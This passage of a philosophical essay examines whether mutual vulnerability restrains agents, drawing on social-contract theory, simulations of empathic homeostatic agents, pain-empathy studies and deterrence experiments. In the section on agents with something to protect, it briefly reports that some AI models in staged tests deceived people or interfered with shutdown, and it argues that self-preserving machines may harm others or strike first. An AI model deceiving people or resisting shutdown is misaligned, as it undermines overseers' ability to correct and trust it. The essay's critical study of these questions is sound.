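Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that social-contract theories confuse the question of who makes the rules with that of whom the rules are for. Someone who can't bargain may still be among those the rules should serve, and Nussbaum thinks this is true of people with severe mental disabilities and of animals. Lister reports that Nussbaum also criticizes Rawls for tying justice to moral capacities that some people lack, although Rawls's defenders reply that he treated those capacities as sufficient but not necessary for a claim to justice.

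Lister tries to keep a role for reciprocity by distinguishing people who won't contribute from people who can't. Lister argues that sharing fairly is a way for people to recognize each other as equals, and that someone who refuses to do his part withholds that recognition. But a severely disabled person who produces nothing shows no disrespect. Lister adds that duties not to kill or torture don't depend on reciprocity.

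### How rules among the strong can protect the weak

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf thinks mutual advantage can do more for the powerless than its critics allow. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that the critics assume only those who contribute may share in the benefits. He drops this assumption and describes a game in which self-interested players share with people who can neither help nor harm them.

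*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes a game in which members of a community meet in changing pairs over repeated rounds, with no known end. In each pair, one member provides a good and decides how much of it to offer the other. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both, but an inactive recipient can do nothing. Members take on these roles at random, so a provider in one round may be an inactive recipient in the next.

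The players follow a rule based on guilt and innocence. A provider must offer half to any innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. Anyone who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Active recipients reject any offer from a guilty provider. A provider who cheats a helpless recipient therefore suffers for it later, when he meets others who know what he did.

Sugden describes a simpler game with the same idea, modeled on the collections that British workers once took up for sick colleagues. One member of a group falls sick in each period, and the others each decide whether to contribute. A member who refuses to help someone in good standing loses his own until he next makes a contribution the rule requires. Members who can never contribute always keep their good standing.

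Suppose the group has ten members, all equally likely to fall sick, and one of them can never contribute. Each contribution lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. The table shows what each of the nine members who can contribute can expect over ten periods.

| Rule | Value of help received | Cost of helping | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help everyone | 24 | 9 | 15 |
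| Help only those who can contribute | 24 | 8 | 16 |

If the rule is to help everyone, an able worker who refuses to help the disabled member saves 1, but he will get no help if he falls sick before he has restored his standing. He gains nothing overall by refusing as long as there is at least a 40 percent chance of another period. The disabled member is safe without being able to threaten anybody, because the able workers depend on each other. The scheme can support only a limited number of such members. If six of the ten could never contribute, an able worker would gain nothing overall from the scheme.

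The last two rows illustrate Eriksson's objection. Helping everyone is better than having no scheme, but the able workers would do better still by leaving out the disabled member. Eriksson asks why self-interested people would choose to punish each other for failing to help someone none of them needs. As the folk theorems imply, punishment can sustain cruel rules as well as kind ones. Slave societies, for example, punished people who helped fugitives.

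Vanderschraaf's players have a reason to help inactive people because they are sometimes inactive themselves. A player who was inactive more than about 29 percent of the time would gain from sharing with everyone, even if every recipient he met as a provider was inactive. But this gives him no reason to include people who are *permanently* inactive if he can tell who they are, and Eriksson thinks he usually can.

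Eriksson considers several ways such people might still count as contributors. They could give love, but then their survival would depend on making someone feel loved. They could obey the law, but that contributes little if they couldn't do much damage by breaking it.

Sugden agrees that the relationship between the able and the disabled workers isn't mutually advantageous, since two self-interested people wouldn't agree to help each other if only one of them could. But he sees how the able workers might come to include the disabled anyway. The rule "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" is only a small mental step from "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can", and excluding people who can't contribute would seem inhumane. Once the more generous rule exists, self-interest is enough to keep everyone following it.

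Including agents of a different kind is harder to explain. A healthy worker may become disabled, but he won't become a horse, so he doesn't need to insure himself against being treated like one. He can also tell a horse from a human at a glance. Vanderschraaf nonetheless thinks that a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to certain nonhuman creatures, and worries that his theory may include too many beings. Van Schoelandt separates the charge that such a society *couldn't* protect the vulnerable from the charges that it might not and that it probably wouldn't. Vanderschraaf's game refutes the first charge, but Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage doesn't guarantee protection, and leaves the conditions that make it more or less likely to further research.

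### Explaining restraint and justifying it

The Athenian envoys could have meant that strong states don't restrain themselves toward weak ones, or that they have no duty to. Writers on this subject often treat these two claims as one. Power might explain when restraint occurs without determining when it is right.

Sugden reads the *Treatise* as a work of psychology meant to explain why people feel obliged to follow rules of property. On that reading, explaining why such rules arise among equals doesn't justify mistreating the weak. Gauthier, however, does aim to give a justification, and his conclusion depends on the claim in the third step that agents have no reason to accept a restraint unless they benefit from the general practice. Someone who rejects that claim can still agree with him about how self-interested agents will behave.

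According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Charles Mills and Carole Pateman use the idea of a contract to explain injustice. They describe white supremacy and male dominance as the results of agreements among the people who benefited from them, and they condemn those agreements.

The two claims also need different kinds of support. What happened at Melos is evidence that powerless people are in danger, but it doesn't show that the Melians had no right to live. The care that people give to relatives who can never repay them shows that restraint doesn't always depend on power. This care doesn't refute Gauthier, because his theory concerns what agents would have reason to do if they took no interest in each other.

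### Peace without cooperation

Unequal strength can make war less likely, as it did in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, but the stronger side may still be taking whatever it wants. If the weaker side has no effective response and never resists, the number of battles will be zero even though the stronger side is defecting all the time.

Gauthier compares how the weaker side fares with how it would have fared if the two sides had never interacted. This is more informative than asking whether the weaker side prefers the arrangement to war, since even the extortionist's victim in the earlier example did better by giving in. She averaged 1.5 per round. If she could have had 2 by living where the extortionist couldn't reach her, the relationship has left her worse off, even though she is right to prefer it to war.

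That comparison can still miss how much the weaker party depends on the stronger one's goodwill. A slave with a kind master might live better than she would have alone, but the master could change his mind tomorrow and she could do nothing about it. Philip Pettit counts this as domination, because domination depends on what the master is able to do to her, whether or not he does it. Hume's creatures would be in the same position even if every human treated them gently.

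The Athenians offered the Melians this kind of peace. If the islanders had surrendered and paid tribute, they could have kept their land and avoided the siege.

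## Whether a being that can be harmed comes to care about others

Hume thought that only human compassion would protect creatures too weak to strike back. Whether other kinds of agents would show such compassion depends on where it comes from. On one view, it comes from being easy to harm. A creature that has to look after its own body, and suffers when it fails to, knows what harm is like and comes to dislike causing it. If so, vulnerability could keep an agent from harming even those it has no reason to fear, which deterrence can't do.

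The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio apply this idea to machines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They start from homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps its internal state within survivable limits. A person whose temperature or blood sugar drifts too far will die, and much of what people do every day helps prevent this. Man and Damasio complain that engineers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself. They expect that a robot able to sense danger to its own existence would have to develop feelings to guide it to safety, according to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*.

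Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, take the argument further in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, summarizes their case by comparing AI systems to sociopaths, who feel little or no concern for other people's pain but do at least fear what might happen to themselves. AI systems feel neither concern nor fear, so they lack both inhibitions. Developers have mostly responded by teaching language models to predict human emotions and act on those predictions. Psychologists call the ability to recognize what someone else feels *cognitive empathy*, and a person can have it and still exploit others, as con men do. Christov-Moore and colleagues want machines to have *affective empathy* too, which means sharing some of the feeling.

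The full argument is that homeostasis leads to feeling, feeling to empathy, and empathy to restraint. The first step is uncertain, because a thermostat keeps a room within limits and presumably feels nothing. Man and Damasio would agree, since they think a machine must also represent its internal state in a way that lets it experience that state. But this doesn't explain what turns a represented state into an experienced one. The later steps are easier to test, because researchers don't need to know whether an agent with needs feels anything to test whether it helps others.

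### Simulated hunger

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, built simple simulated agents that have to keep themselves fed. They started from an experiment in which two brown capuchin monkeys sat on opposite sides of a mesh, and the one that could reach the food shared it with the other.

In the simplest simulation, one agent (the Possessor) controls the food and the other (the Partner) can only wait. Each is either well fed or hungry. At every step a well-fed agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it eats. The Possessor chooses between eating and passing the food to the Partner. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

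The Possessor learns by trial and error. Its reward depends on its drive, D, a number that measures how far its internal state is from the ideal:

reward = β(D before − D after)

Here β is a positive constant. Eating when hungry lowers D and earns a positive reward, while becoming hungry raises D and earns a negative one. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 training runs for each. In two versions, they added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own, so the Possessor was also penalized when the Partner became hungry.

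| Version | Does the Possessor observe the Partner's hunger? | Does that hunger raise the Possessor's drive? | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely shares |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shares often, whether or not the Partner is hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Shares mainly when the Partner is hungry |

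A Possessor that cares only about its own hunger never gains by giving food away, even if it observes the Partner's hunger. The same pattern appeared in two more complicated environments. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to reach the Partner.

The other environment comes closer to mutual vulnerability. Both agents gather food in a field, and either can have an accident that leaves it unable to move and dependent on the other for food. But neither agent learned to help unless its partner's hunger added to its own drive. When it did, Yoshida and Man recorded one agent bringing food to an immobilized partner and getting it moving again.

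The agents in the field had little selfish reason to help each other, though. Their discount factor was 0.99 per step, and each could expect an accident about once in 2,000 steps. On average, a loss from the next accident therefore counted for only about 5 percent of the same loss now. More patient agents might have learned to exchange help, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

When one agent starves, the run ends for both, so an agent that wanted to survive would have a selfish reason to feed its partner. But the reward formula counts only changes in drive and has no penalty for the end of a run, so a well-fed agent loses almost no reward when its partner starves. These agents regulate their hunger, but they don't value staying alive in the way Man and Damasio had in mind.

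The Possessor also gave up little by helping. Suppose a Possessor can see the Partner's hunger. It eats whenever it is hungry, and passes the food only when it is well fed and the Partner is hungry. The Partner will then be hungry about 9 percent of the time and the Possessor less than 1 percent. A patient Possessor does better this way than by letting the Partner go hungry, even if the Partner's drive has a weight of only about 0.01, compared with the 0.5 that Yoshida and Man used.

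Most importantly, Yoshida and Man built in the Possessor's concern for the Partner. It didn't develop out of the Possessor's own needs. They acknowledge that agents seem to need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis before they will help. This counts against the claim that having needs is enough to make an agent care about the needs of others.

### Reading another agent's feelings

In the first simulations, an agent with empathy had direct access to its partner's internal state, whereas real animals have to judge it from faces, sounds and behavior. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that depended on how well fed it was. The Possessor learned to infer its own hunger from its own expressions, then used the same method to infer the Partner's.

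This worked when the Partner's inferred hunger also raised the Possessor's drive. In the environment with five positions in a row, the two agents survived together for an average of about 2,100 to 2,800 steps. With cognitive empathy alone they lasted about 350, which is roughly how long an unfed Partner takes to starve when it starts at the ideal energy level.

Here an agent's own needs contribute something, because it uses them to interpret another's, but how much they contribute is less clear. Agents with full empathy lasted more than twice as long when they had learned to read their own expressions as when they used an untrained, random method. For agents with affective empathy alone, the difference was too small to be reliable. Even the untrained agents did better than agents with no concern for the Partner, which Yoshida and Man didn't expect and couldn't fully explain.

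The method also assumes that both agents express hunger in exactly the same way. Yoshida and Man justify this by comparing the agents to animals of the same species. An agent that used its own expressions to interpret a very different being could misread it badly and bring food at the wrong time, even if it were strongly motivated to help.

### People who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. They are as easy to injure as anyone else, and may be injured more often because they get no warning. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes a man named Paul who, as a child, broke his own fingers when his parents refused him a snack. If people had to have felt pain to care about the pain of others, people like Paul should not care about it.

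The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) by comparing pain-insensitive patients with a control group. According to The Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), none of the twelve patients showed discomfort when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or applied heat of 50 degrees Celsius.

The patients rated descriptions of painful events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, much as other people did. They were also about as likely to see pain in facial expressions, and they scored no lower on a questionnaire about emotional empathy. But when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, without seeing the victim's face or hearing a cry, they generally thought the accidents less painful than the control group did and were less upset by them. Patients with more emotional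 empathy gave higher pain ratings, but the control group showed no such relationship.

Danziger later scanned the brains of pain-insensitive people while they looked at pictures such as a finger caught in a pair of shears. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* reports that he expected a huge difference from the control group, but two brain regions involved in pain responded similarly in both groups. In the patients, empathy was associated with activity in other regions, which help people take someone else's emotional perspective. Danziger describes this empathy as "far from automatic". *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, a study that used hypnosis to dull people's own pain, suggests caution about the similarity between the groups, because the two regions may respond to anything important, not specifically to pain.

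Paul finds it hard to show empathy for someone in pain, so the condition may affect people differently. But the experiments suggest that people can care about a kind of suffering they have never felt. They don't show that a being with no feelings at all could do so, because the patients know emotional pain and may be drawing on it. Marco Loggia, a researcher who commented on the brain study, suggested that people who empathize with a dog that has hurt its tail might use the same brain regions as pain-insensitive people.

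More pain doesn't necessarily bring more empathy, either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites studies in which people with chronic pain watched others in pain and had weaker responses in the brain areas that process bodily sensation.

### Dulling pain for an hour

Researchers can also temporarily reduce people's pain and test whether their empathy falls too. *A pill as a quick solution* (Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments, with 80 and 114 participants, in which people who had taken a single dose of the painkiller paracetamol showed less empathy for others in pain. *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) reports that the drug also reduced empathy for other people's pleasure, so it may dull emotional responses in general.

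The effect hasn't held up well. Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, gave 127 people either paracetamol or sugar and found no significant overall difference in empathy, though men who took the drug rated the pain in pictures lower on one task. Banwinkler and colleagues surveyed 940 people and found no relationship between how often they took painkillers and their self-reported empathy or helpfulness. People who said they took painkillers readily scored slightly lower on both empathic concern and helpfulness, but this might reflect what sort of people they are.

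Other experiments use a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient that participants believe is a strong painkiller. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, concluded that empathy for pain is grounded in one's own pain. Participants who took the placebo felt less pain themselves and rated other people's pain lower. A drug that blocks the body's natural opioids removed both effects.

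The same laboratory in Vienna then tested whether a placebo painkiller would make people less helpful. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) told participants that a person they had met was about to receive six electric shocks. Participants could prevent between one and five of the shocks by squeezing a handgrip hard enough. The other person was an accomplice and received no shocks. The placebo and control groups had 45 participants each. The placebo group helped less often than the control group when a squeeze would prevent only one shock, but about as often when it would prevent more.

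The placebo did not significantly reduce participants' ratings of the other person's pain or of their own discomfort at watching it, although Hartmann and colleagues had expected it to, based on earlier studies. In an exploratory analysis, however, people whose own pain fell more reported less discomfort at the other person's pain and helped less. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021), Hartmann, Riva and colleagues used a placebo gel to numb the right hands of 45 people. The gel did not make them less sensitive to pictures of injured right hands than to pictures of injured left hands.

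Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people a drug expected to make them more sensitive to pain. It made them less sensitive instead, and they also found it less unpleasant to watch someone else in pain. Their responses to their own pain and to another person's pain again changed in the same direction. Braunstein and colleagues note that the placebo studies they rely on all come from their own laboratory and still need independent replication.

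These experiments are modest evidence that feeling pain oneself makes other people's pain more unpleasant. They are weaker evidence about restraint, because participants could only choose whether to help and had no chance to gain by hurting someone. The participants also already cared about others to some degree, so the experiments can't show what would make a being start to care.

### An agent with something to protect

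The main objection to building vulnerable machines is that an agent with something to lose has a reason to protect itself at others' expense. Hobbes's settlers attacked their neighbors because they feared being attacked. The Possessor without empathy keeps itself well fed while its Partner starves. In staged tests, some current AI models have deceived people or interfered with attempts to shut them down, even though they had no bodies to protect.

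Empathy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent's own hunger counts for twice as much as its partner's, so if there is only enough food for one, it will feed itself. An agent may also be able to relieve the distress it shares without helping. In the 2025 version, the Possessor responds to the hunger that the Partner *expresses*, so if it had more options, it could lower its own drive by walking away or by preventing the Partner from looking hungry. People face a similar temptation, and Hartmann and colleagues mention that distress at someone else's suffering can get in the way of helping.

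One reply, implicit in the comparison with sociopaths, is that a machine that fears nothing isn't safe either, since nobody can deter it. That may be true, but it is an argument about incentives, and it would apply even to a machine that cared about nobody. Having something to fear also gives a machine a motive to strike first.

A better reply is that these researchers propose more than self-preservation. Christov-Moore and colleagues want machines that are both vulnerable and empathic, and Yoshida and Man conclude that designers must add a link between one agent's state and another's. But if designers have to add concern for others anyway, the machine may not need to be vulnerable at all. The 2025 simulations suggest that having its own needs might help it understand the needs of others. That help would be most useful between similar beings, and pain-insensitive people seem to understand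 a good deal about others without it.

### Harm, self-protection and concern

The food-sharing simulation helps to separate being harmable from valuing one's own safety, and both of these from valuing someone else's. Suppose the Possessor can observe the Partner's hunger, and its drive is

D = a × (its own hunger) + b × (the Partner's hunger)

Whatever the weights a and b are, either agent can starve, so both can always be harmed. The Possessor's response to that risk depends entirely on those weights.

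| a | b | What the Possessor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Has no reason to prefer eating or sharing |
| 1 | 0 | Always eats, and lets the Partner starve |
| 1 | 0.5 | Eats when it is hungry, and otherwise feeds the Partner if the Partner is hungry |
| 0 | 1 | Always passes the food, and starves |

Yoshida and Man tested only the second and third of these agents. The last one shows that an agent can value another's safety without valuing its own. Outside the simulation, such an agent would probably still eat sometimes, because it couldn't feed anyone if it died. It would protect itself for the Partner's sake and stop when the Partner was better off without it. An agent that valued only itself would not have that reason to stop.

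Making the Possessor easier to starve would not raise b, because Yoshida and Man set the value of b themselves. Natural selection may have produced something like b in capuchin monkeys, although Frans de Waal, the primatologist who ran the original experiments, has also described the monkeys' sharing as a form of reciprocity.

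## Laboratory experiments with people and machines

An experimenter can give two strangers, or only one of them, the power to hurt the other and then count the attacks. This tests whether such power restrains people or frightens them into striking first, although the stakes are only a few dollars and the players usually never meet.

### The trucking game

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in 1960. Two players each ran a trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and earned more the faster they delivered their goods. *Negotiation In Psychology* describes how each player could choose between two routes. The short route included a one-lane stretch that the trucks entered from opposite ends, so one had to wait or back up. The long route was always open, but taking it lost money. Together, the players earned the most by taking turns on the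 short route.

Deutsch and Krauss gave some players a gate that could block the short road to the other player's truck. Over 20 trips, pairs without gates made a joint profit of about $2. Pairs in which only one player, Acme, had a gate lost about $4, and pairs with two gates lost nearly $9. Even the other player, Bolt, lost less when only Acme had a gate than when both did. Deutsch's *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same order. Players had the most trouble agreeing when both could make threats, had somewhat less when one could, and did best when neither could.

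This result seems to count against the view that mutual vulnerability reduces conflict, but a gate is an unusual deterrent. A player could close it before the other had done anything wrong, so it was as useful for bullying as for punishing. Critics also objected that closing a gate was both a threat and an injury, which made it impossible to tell which of the two made pairs do worse. The players were competing for imaginary money, and when the psychologist Philip Gallo used real money in 1966, pairs did much better, even with gates.

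### Attacks that gain nothing

A trucker could hope to profit from blocking the road, but Abbink and de Haan (2014) removed that motive in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. Pairs of players accumulated earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all accumulated earnings, earned far less from then on and could no longer strike back. The attacker gained no money, so the only incentive to attack was to stop the other player from attacking first.

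Even so, Abbink, Dong and Huang report in *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019) that up to 80 percent of participants struck. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and concluded that players strongly feared that others were nasty but weren't nasty themselves. They also found that trust could considerably reduce the hostility.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tested the role of fear more directly in *Preemptive strike*. In their game, two strangers each see a red button on a screen. If neither presses their button before time runs out, both receive the highest possible payoff. Pressing it lowers the attacker's payoff, lowers the victim's payoff more, and disables the victim's button. Simunovic describes the game in more detail in *The Preemptive Strike Game*. Nearly half of the players attacked when both had a working button, but only 1 participant in 26 did when the opponent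 had no way to attack.

People who attacked out of spite would have done so in both versions, so most of the attackers must have been reacting to their own vulnerability to attack. Because a first strike ruled out retaliation, they were in the position of Schelling's gunfighters, except that neither player had a quarrel with the other.

The players who attacked may have been acting reasonably. Suppose a player loses 1 by attacking and 10 by being attacked. A player who is sure of striking first should attack if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the other will. If nearly half of all players attack, the fear of being attacked is justified, and each player who attacks out of fear gives others more reason to do the same.

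Simunovic also expected people to attack members of another group more often than members of their own, but found no difference. The groups were "minimal" ones, which experimenters create on some trivial basis, and members of both could lose the same things and hurt each other in the same way, so the result is weak evidence about agents of different kinds. In the first of three experiments on a group version of the game, Song (2023, *Preemptive Strikes or not*) found that people facing a possible attack felt intense fear and hope but did not change how they behaved.

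### An arms race with rockets

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink and colleagues let players build their own weapons. They paired 228 students at an Australian university for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery, could buy one rocket for $1, and could attack for $1.50. In the last round, players could only attack. A victim lost all earlier lottery winnings and 90 percent of any later ones. The instructions used terms such as "tokens" and "deactivation" instead of military language.

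An attacker who had more rockets than his opponent destroyed the opponent and survived. If he had fewer, he destroyed only himself, and if they had the same number, the attack destroyed both.

In theory, nobody should have attacked or bought a rocket. An attack in the last round costs $1.50 and gains nothing, so a player who only wants money won't make one. Reasoning backward from the last round rules out attacks and rockets in every earlier round, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. This prediction is the same for all four versions of the game.

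| Version | Pairs | Pairs with an attack | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, arsenals visible | 29 | 13 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | $7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | $2.43 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | $3.27 |

In 12 of the 29 pairs in the first version, both players bought a rocket every round and so stayed level. None of them attacked, since attacking would have been suicidal. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of these pairs ended in an attack. The attacker was always the player with more rockets, and nine of the 13 attacked as soon as they had the advantage.

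By a rough calculation, even a slight fear of being attacked could justify attacking first. If the lotteries pay $2.50 a round, or $30 in all, attacking costs $1.50 and being attacked costs at least $27. Leaving aside the price of further rockets, a player who is ahead should attack if there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the other player will otherwise attack later.

The players' explanations also point to fear. Of those who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82 percent said they did so for insurance or security, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to attack. But three of the 13 attacks came in the final round, when an opponent with fewer rockets could no longer do harm. Fear can't explain those three attacks, and Abbink and colleagues suggest they may have been motivated by spite.

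Hiding the arsenals nearly ended attacks, although players spent about as much on rockets as before. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these pairs attacked. All three attacks in this version destroyed both players, and one of the attackers pressed the button by mistake. A player who can't see the other's rockets can never be sure that an attack isn't suicidal. The same kind of ignorance protected the American bombers that a hurricane had immobilized.

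### Small gaps and wide gaps

Starting one player half a rocket ahead made attacks more common, though the difference from the first version was only just statistically significant. Nine of the 30 players with the head start attacked in the first round, before their opponents had done anything.

They had some reason to worry. Since a player can buy one rocket per round, an opponent who is half a rocket behind may be half a rocket ahead in the next round. If the gap is one and a half, the opponent will still be behind after buying one, so the stronger player has time to notice and respond. Fifteen of the 21 attacks took place when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace kept a gap of at least one and a half. In three of those, the weaker player never bought a rocket. In two others, the player who started behind overtook the favored one and kept buying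 to stay safely in front.

A wide gap therefore let the stronger player wait and see, as the English Channel let Britain do. The weaker player was safe only as long as the stronger one felt no need to attack.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model fits these results better than backward reasoning from the last round. In their model, unequal strength can make both sides less likely to attack, but only if one side is so dominant that a surprise attack would hardly change the outcome. A lead of half a rocket is far from dominance because a single purchase can reverse it.

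The model explains the peace between equals less well. In the model, two equal groups may well fight, because each can gain by striking first. Equal players in the rocket game can't gain this way, because the rules guarantee that attacking an equal also destroys the attacker. Abbink and colleagues credit the balance of power with keeping the peace, but their equal players also had a perfect second-strike capability. Two equally armed countries might lack that capability, and equality alone could then be as dangerous as it was for the players with red buttons.

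### Trade between unequal players

In the fourth version, one player again started half a rocket ahead, but the two could also bargain over $7 in each round. They had 60 seconds to state their demands. If the demands added up to $7 or less, each player received what he had asked for. Otherwise, each received only his lottery payoff. An attack ended the bargaining permanently.

Attacks fell from 70 percent of pairs to 27 percent. The peaceful pairs nearly always reached an agreement, usually an equal split. If the lotteries pay $2.50 on average, an equal split is worth $1 more to each player in every round. A player who attacks in the first round therefore gives up $11 in later trade on top of the $1.50. That raises the risk of attack a player can reasonably tolerate from about 6 percent to about 32 percent. Some players seemed to tolerate more risk. Eight of the 19 peaceful pairs stayed only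 half a rocket apart in almost every round, and in four of these neither player bought anything.

Having more rockets hardly improved a player's share of the $7, so there was little sign of extortion. Players could easily have punished a refusal to share, but doing so would also have ended a profitable arrangement.

The players may have held back because they had more to lose, but trade also gave them a minute of contact in every round and a growing record of successful agreements, which may have built trust. A version of the experiment with the same contact but less valuable trade would help separate the two explanations.

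### Fighting before the other side grows stronger

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. A "rising" player offers a share of 10 tokens to a "declining" player, who can accept or fight. If he accepts, they repeat this in a second stage with another 10 tokens. A fight in either stage is for all 20 tokens and normally costs each player 5. The declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30 percent chance in the second.

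Fighting at once earns the declining player 11 tokens on average (0.8 × 20 − 5). The rising player can hand over at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so the theory predicts a fight every time.

The rising player can never start a fight, so the declining player has no surprise attack to fear. This makes the experiment a good complement to the others, where that fear was the main motive.

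| Version | Average value of fighting at once to the declining player | Prediction | Fights in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift (chance of winning starts at 70%) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each game | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 games | 11 | War | 37.4% |
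| Fighting costs each player 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs each player 1 | 15 | War | 71.8% |

The last two rows are direct evidence that mutual vulnerability can deter fighting. When fighting became more expensive for both players, they fought much less and had almost stopped by the later rounds. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, the declining player fought only 8 percent of the time.

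This result is consistent with the red-button experiment, because a declining player who starts a fight pays the 9 tokens even if he wins, while someone who presses a red button first avoids the larger loss. Chassang and Padró i Miquel drew much the same distinction between nuclear weapons and guns.

The theory correctly predicts the direction of most changes but not their size. Many players fought where it predicts peace, partly because rising players offered too little. Even when promises were binding, rising players offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42 percent of cases. Declining players also seem to have cared about fairness. When fighting cost 9, a first offer of 7 should have satisfied them, but they insisted on 10, half of the total.

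Chat reduced fighting more than the theory predicts, since nothing the players wrote was binding. Many pairs used it to agree on an equal split in both stages. A first offer of 5 tokens led to a fight 66 percent of the time in the basic game but 31 percent after chat. Rising players could also announce a planned second offer on the computer screen, but these announcements had no effect. Players seem to have found conversation more persuasive than an announced number.

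### Being able to punish a cheat

In *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, Van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2016) studied cheating instead of attack. Each of 84 students could divide 20 chips with a stranger, or trust the stranger to divide 60. The experimenters varied what a student could do about an unfair division.

| If the student rejects the division | Students who trusted the stranger | Chips students expected to receive | Chips strangers actually gave |
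|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50% | 16.4 | 27.7 |
| Both lose half | 76% | 21.8 | 25.4 |
| Both lose everything | 81% | 24.0 | 27.8 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 156 other students played the stranger's part. They gave away nearly half of the chips whether or not anyone could punish them. Those who could be punished said they were more concerned about a rejection, but the amounts they gave didn't differ significantly.

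The power to punish mainly changed the behavior of the people who held it, by making them willing to trust, though they would have done well to trust without it. Raub's review of experiments with pledges pointed to a similar wish for protection against cheating. However, van Dijk and colleagues paid everyone the same €3.50 in the end, and more of the strangers might have cheated if real money had been at stake.

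### Exploiting a cooperative machine

A student and a computer program are not vulnerable to each other in the way two students are. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments to test whether people cooperate as much with an AI system as with a person. Participants played each game only once, for small amounts of real money. The AI's choices copied those of earlier human players, so it was as cooperative as a person.

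In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for himself and none for the first player. The last row of the table comes from a longer game in which the partner has already taken a risk purely for the participant's benefit.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
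|---|---|---|
| Trust game (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Returning a kindness | 43% | 22% |

People cooperated less with AI because they were tempted to profit from its cooperation, not because they distrusted it. In the trust game, 83 percent of second players expected the AI to cooperate and 79 percent expected a person to. The stag hunt supports this explanation. Distrust is the main reason to defect in that game, and the difference between human and AI partners was too small to be statistically reliable.

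Retaliation can't explain the difference, since neither a person nor an AI could retaliate in a game played once with an anonymous partner. The difference may depend on whether anyone gets hurt. A person who receives no points goes home with less money, while a program has no use for money. Participants who exploited a kind partner also felt significantly less guilty if it was an AI. In the terms of Yoshida and Man's simulations, they gave less weight to an AI partner's loss.

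Karpus and colleagues came closest to testing this in four follow-up experiments. They told half of the participants that the AI earned money for an institution, so somebody stood to lose. People were still keen to exploit the AI in the trust game, though the results in chicken were less clear. Karpus and colleagues point out that depriving an institution of money differs from harming a particular person. It also differs from harming the AI. None of the experiments with AI described here varied how much the machine could lose, so they can't show whether people would treat a vulnerable machine better.

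### A different result in Japan

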